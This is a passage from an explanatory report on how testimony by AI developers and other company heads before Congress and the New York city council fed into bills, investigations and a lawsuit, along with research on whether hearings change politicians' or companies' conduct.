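In November the council voted 44–5 for another of Menin's technology bills, which bans surveillance pricing, the practice of using people's personal data to set individual prices. Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* reported that Mayor Zohran Mamdani supported it. The council could point to outside tests of the practice, including one that found price differences of up to 23% on a large grocery delivery platform. It has much less evidence of that kind for the AI bills. The developers' testimony gave members positions to quote but few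 measurements that would help them write a validation standard.

### Bills and inquiries in Congress

The 2023 hearing came closest to producing a federal law. In June Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230. Altman had told senators that OpenAI was not claiming that protection. In December Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill without a formal vote, but Ted Cruz objected. Hawley and Blumenthal had also published a framework in September that included licensing by an independent body, much like the system Altman had endorsed before he became less supportive of it. Neither the bill nor the framework became law in that Congress.

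Company testimony had less influence on later bills. Cruz introduced his regulatory sandbox bill four months after the May 2025 hearing, but he had promised it at the hearing. Hawley announced his liability bill the day before his September 2026 hearing, which no developer attended.

Congress has also investigated the subject of Altman's answer to Kennedy, apparently without using the answer. On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman about possible conflicts of interest and asked for a briefing and for documents going back to 2015, due by 22 May (House Oversight Committee, 2026). The letter relied on news reports and on disclosures in the Musk trial, including a report that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. It did not cite his Senate testimony.

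Huang's testimony is more directly linked to legislation. When Mast and Moolenaar released his transcript, they urged Congress to pass export-control legislation before the end of the year. Similar provisions had failed in the previous year's defence bill. The House Intelligence Committee has asked him to attend a classified hearing on 9 December. The Justice Department's inquiry does not stem from the testimony, since some of its subpoenas to Nvidia are months old.

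### In court

Molo's cross-examination is the clearest use of a developer's testimony in a lawsuit. He used Altman's Senate answer about equity to attack his honesty, alongside testimony from former colleagues and board members that Altman had misled people. Altman's lawyers complained in a brief of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". The jury heard so many other accusations that it is impossible to say how much the Senate answer counted.

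Still, its use three years later shows why lawyers worry about hearings. Kennedy had asked a half-joking question about pay, and neither he nor the subcommittee publicly followed up on the answer, but an opponent with a financial motive and the right to cross-examine pursued it much further.

There is no sign yet that the October 2026 testimony has been used in a similar way. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in could try to quote what OpenAI's witness told the New York council about testing and delayed releases, but she said little about the break-in itself.

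### Whether hearings change anything

The best-known research concerns presidents. *Investigating the President* (2014), by the political scientists Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler, compared the number of days Congress spent on investigative hearings each month from 1953 to 2006 with the president's approval rating. Twenty more days of hearings in a month was associated with a fall in approval of about 2.5 percentage points. Because committees might investigate presidents who are already in trouble, Kriner and Schickler also ran a survey experiment. People who read accusations of misconduct thought less of the president, and the effect was larger when the same accusations were attributed to a congressional committee.

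Their book of the same name, published in 2016, extended the data to 1898–2014 and argued that investigations also change policy, sometimes by building support for a law and sometimes by leading the president to act first to head one off. The Senate's inquiry into the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976 fits both descriptions. President Ford banned political assassinations by executive order before the committee published its final report, and Congress passed a law on intelligence surveillance in 1978.

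The legal scholar Brian Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018) compared problems at government agencies that committees had taken up in oversight hearings with similar problems that they had not. Those with a hearing were roughly a fifth less likely to recur. Some of the difference may be because committees chose problems that agencies could easily fix.

Much less research covers private companies, and what exists mostly measures political pressure in general. Sara Fisher Ellison and Catherine Wolfram, in *Coordinating on Lower Prices* (2006), studied American drug companies in the early 1990s, when the Clinton administration was threatening to control health costs. They found that the companies coordinated on a specific, modest price increase, but found only mixed evidence that those with most to lose from regulation held back more than the others. Stephen Erfle and Henry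 McMillan (1990) found that large oil companies restrained their heating-oil prices in the late 1970s when television coverage of the energy crisis was heavy.

In both industries the companies faced a credible threat of regulation, and they changed something the public could easily see. A president who loses popularity also loses influence over Congress, and an agency depends on Congress for its budget. An AI developer doesn't depend on popularity or Congress in these ways, so the figures for presidents and agencies can't be applied to it. The survey experiment probably applies better, since a committee's accusation might well damage a company's reputation more than a journalist's accusation would, but nobody seems to have tested this on AI companies.

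After a company head testifies, a related law may pass within months, take many years, or not pass at all. In March 1966 the president of General Motors apologised to a Senate subcommittee for the company's hiring of investigators to look into Ralph Nader, who had criticised the safety of cars. Congress passed a federal car safety law within six months. Henry Waxman held his tobacco hearing in 1994, and the law he sponsored to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco passed in 2009. Seven years after Mark Zuckerberg testified in 2018, Congress had still not passed a general privacy law.

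President Johnson had already asked for a car safety law before the 1966 apology, so the hearing helped a proposal that already had powerful support. AI developers testified in 2026 under a president who has repeatedly rejected more regulation of their industry. Nvidia tightened its controls around the time of Huang's testimony, creating the compliance post and requiring customers to use software that tracks chips. But it was also facing Justice Department subpoenas and a scandal over which its chief executive had lost his job for 11 days, and any of these could have been the reason.
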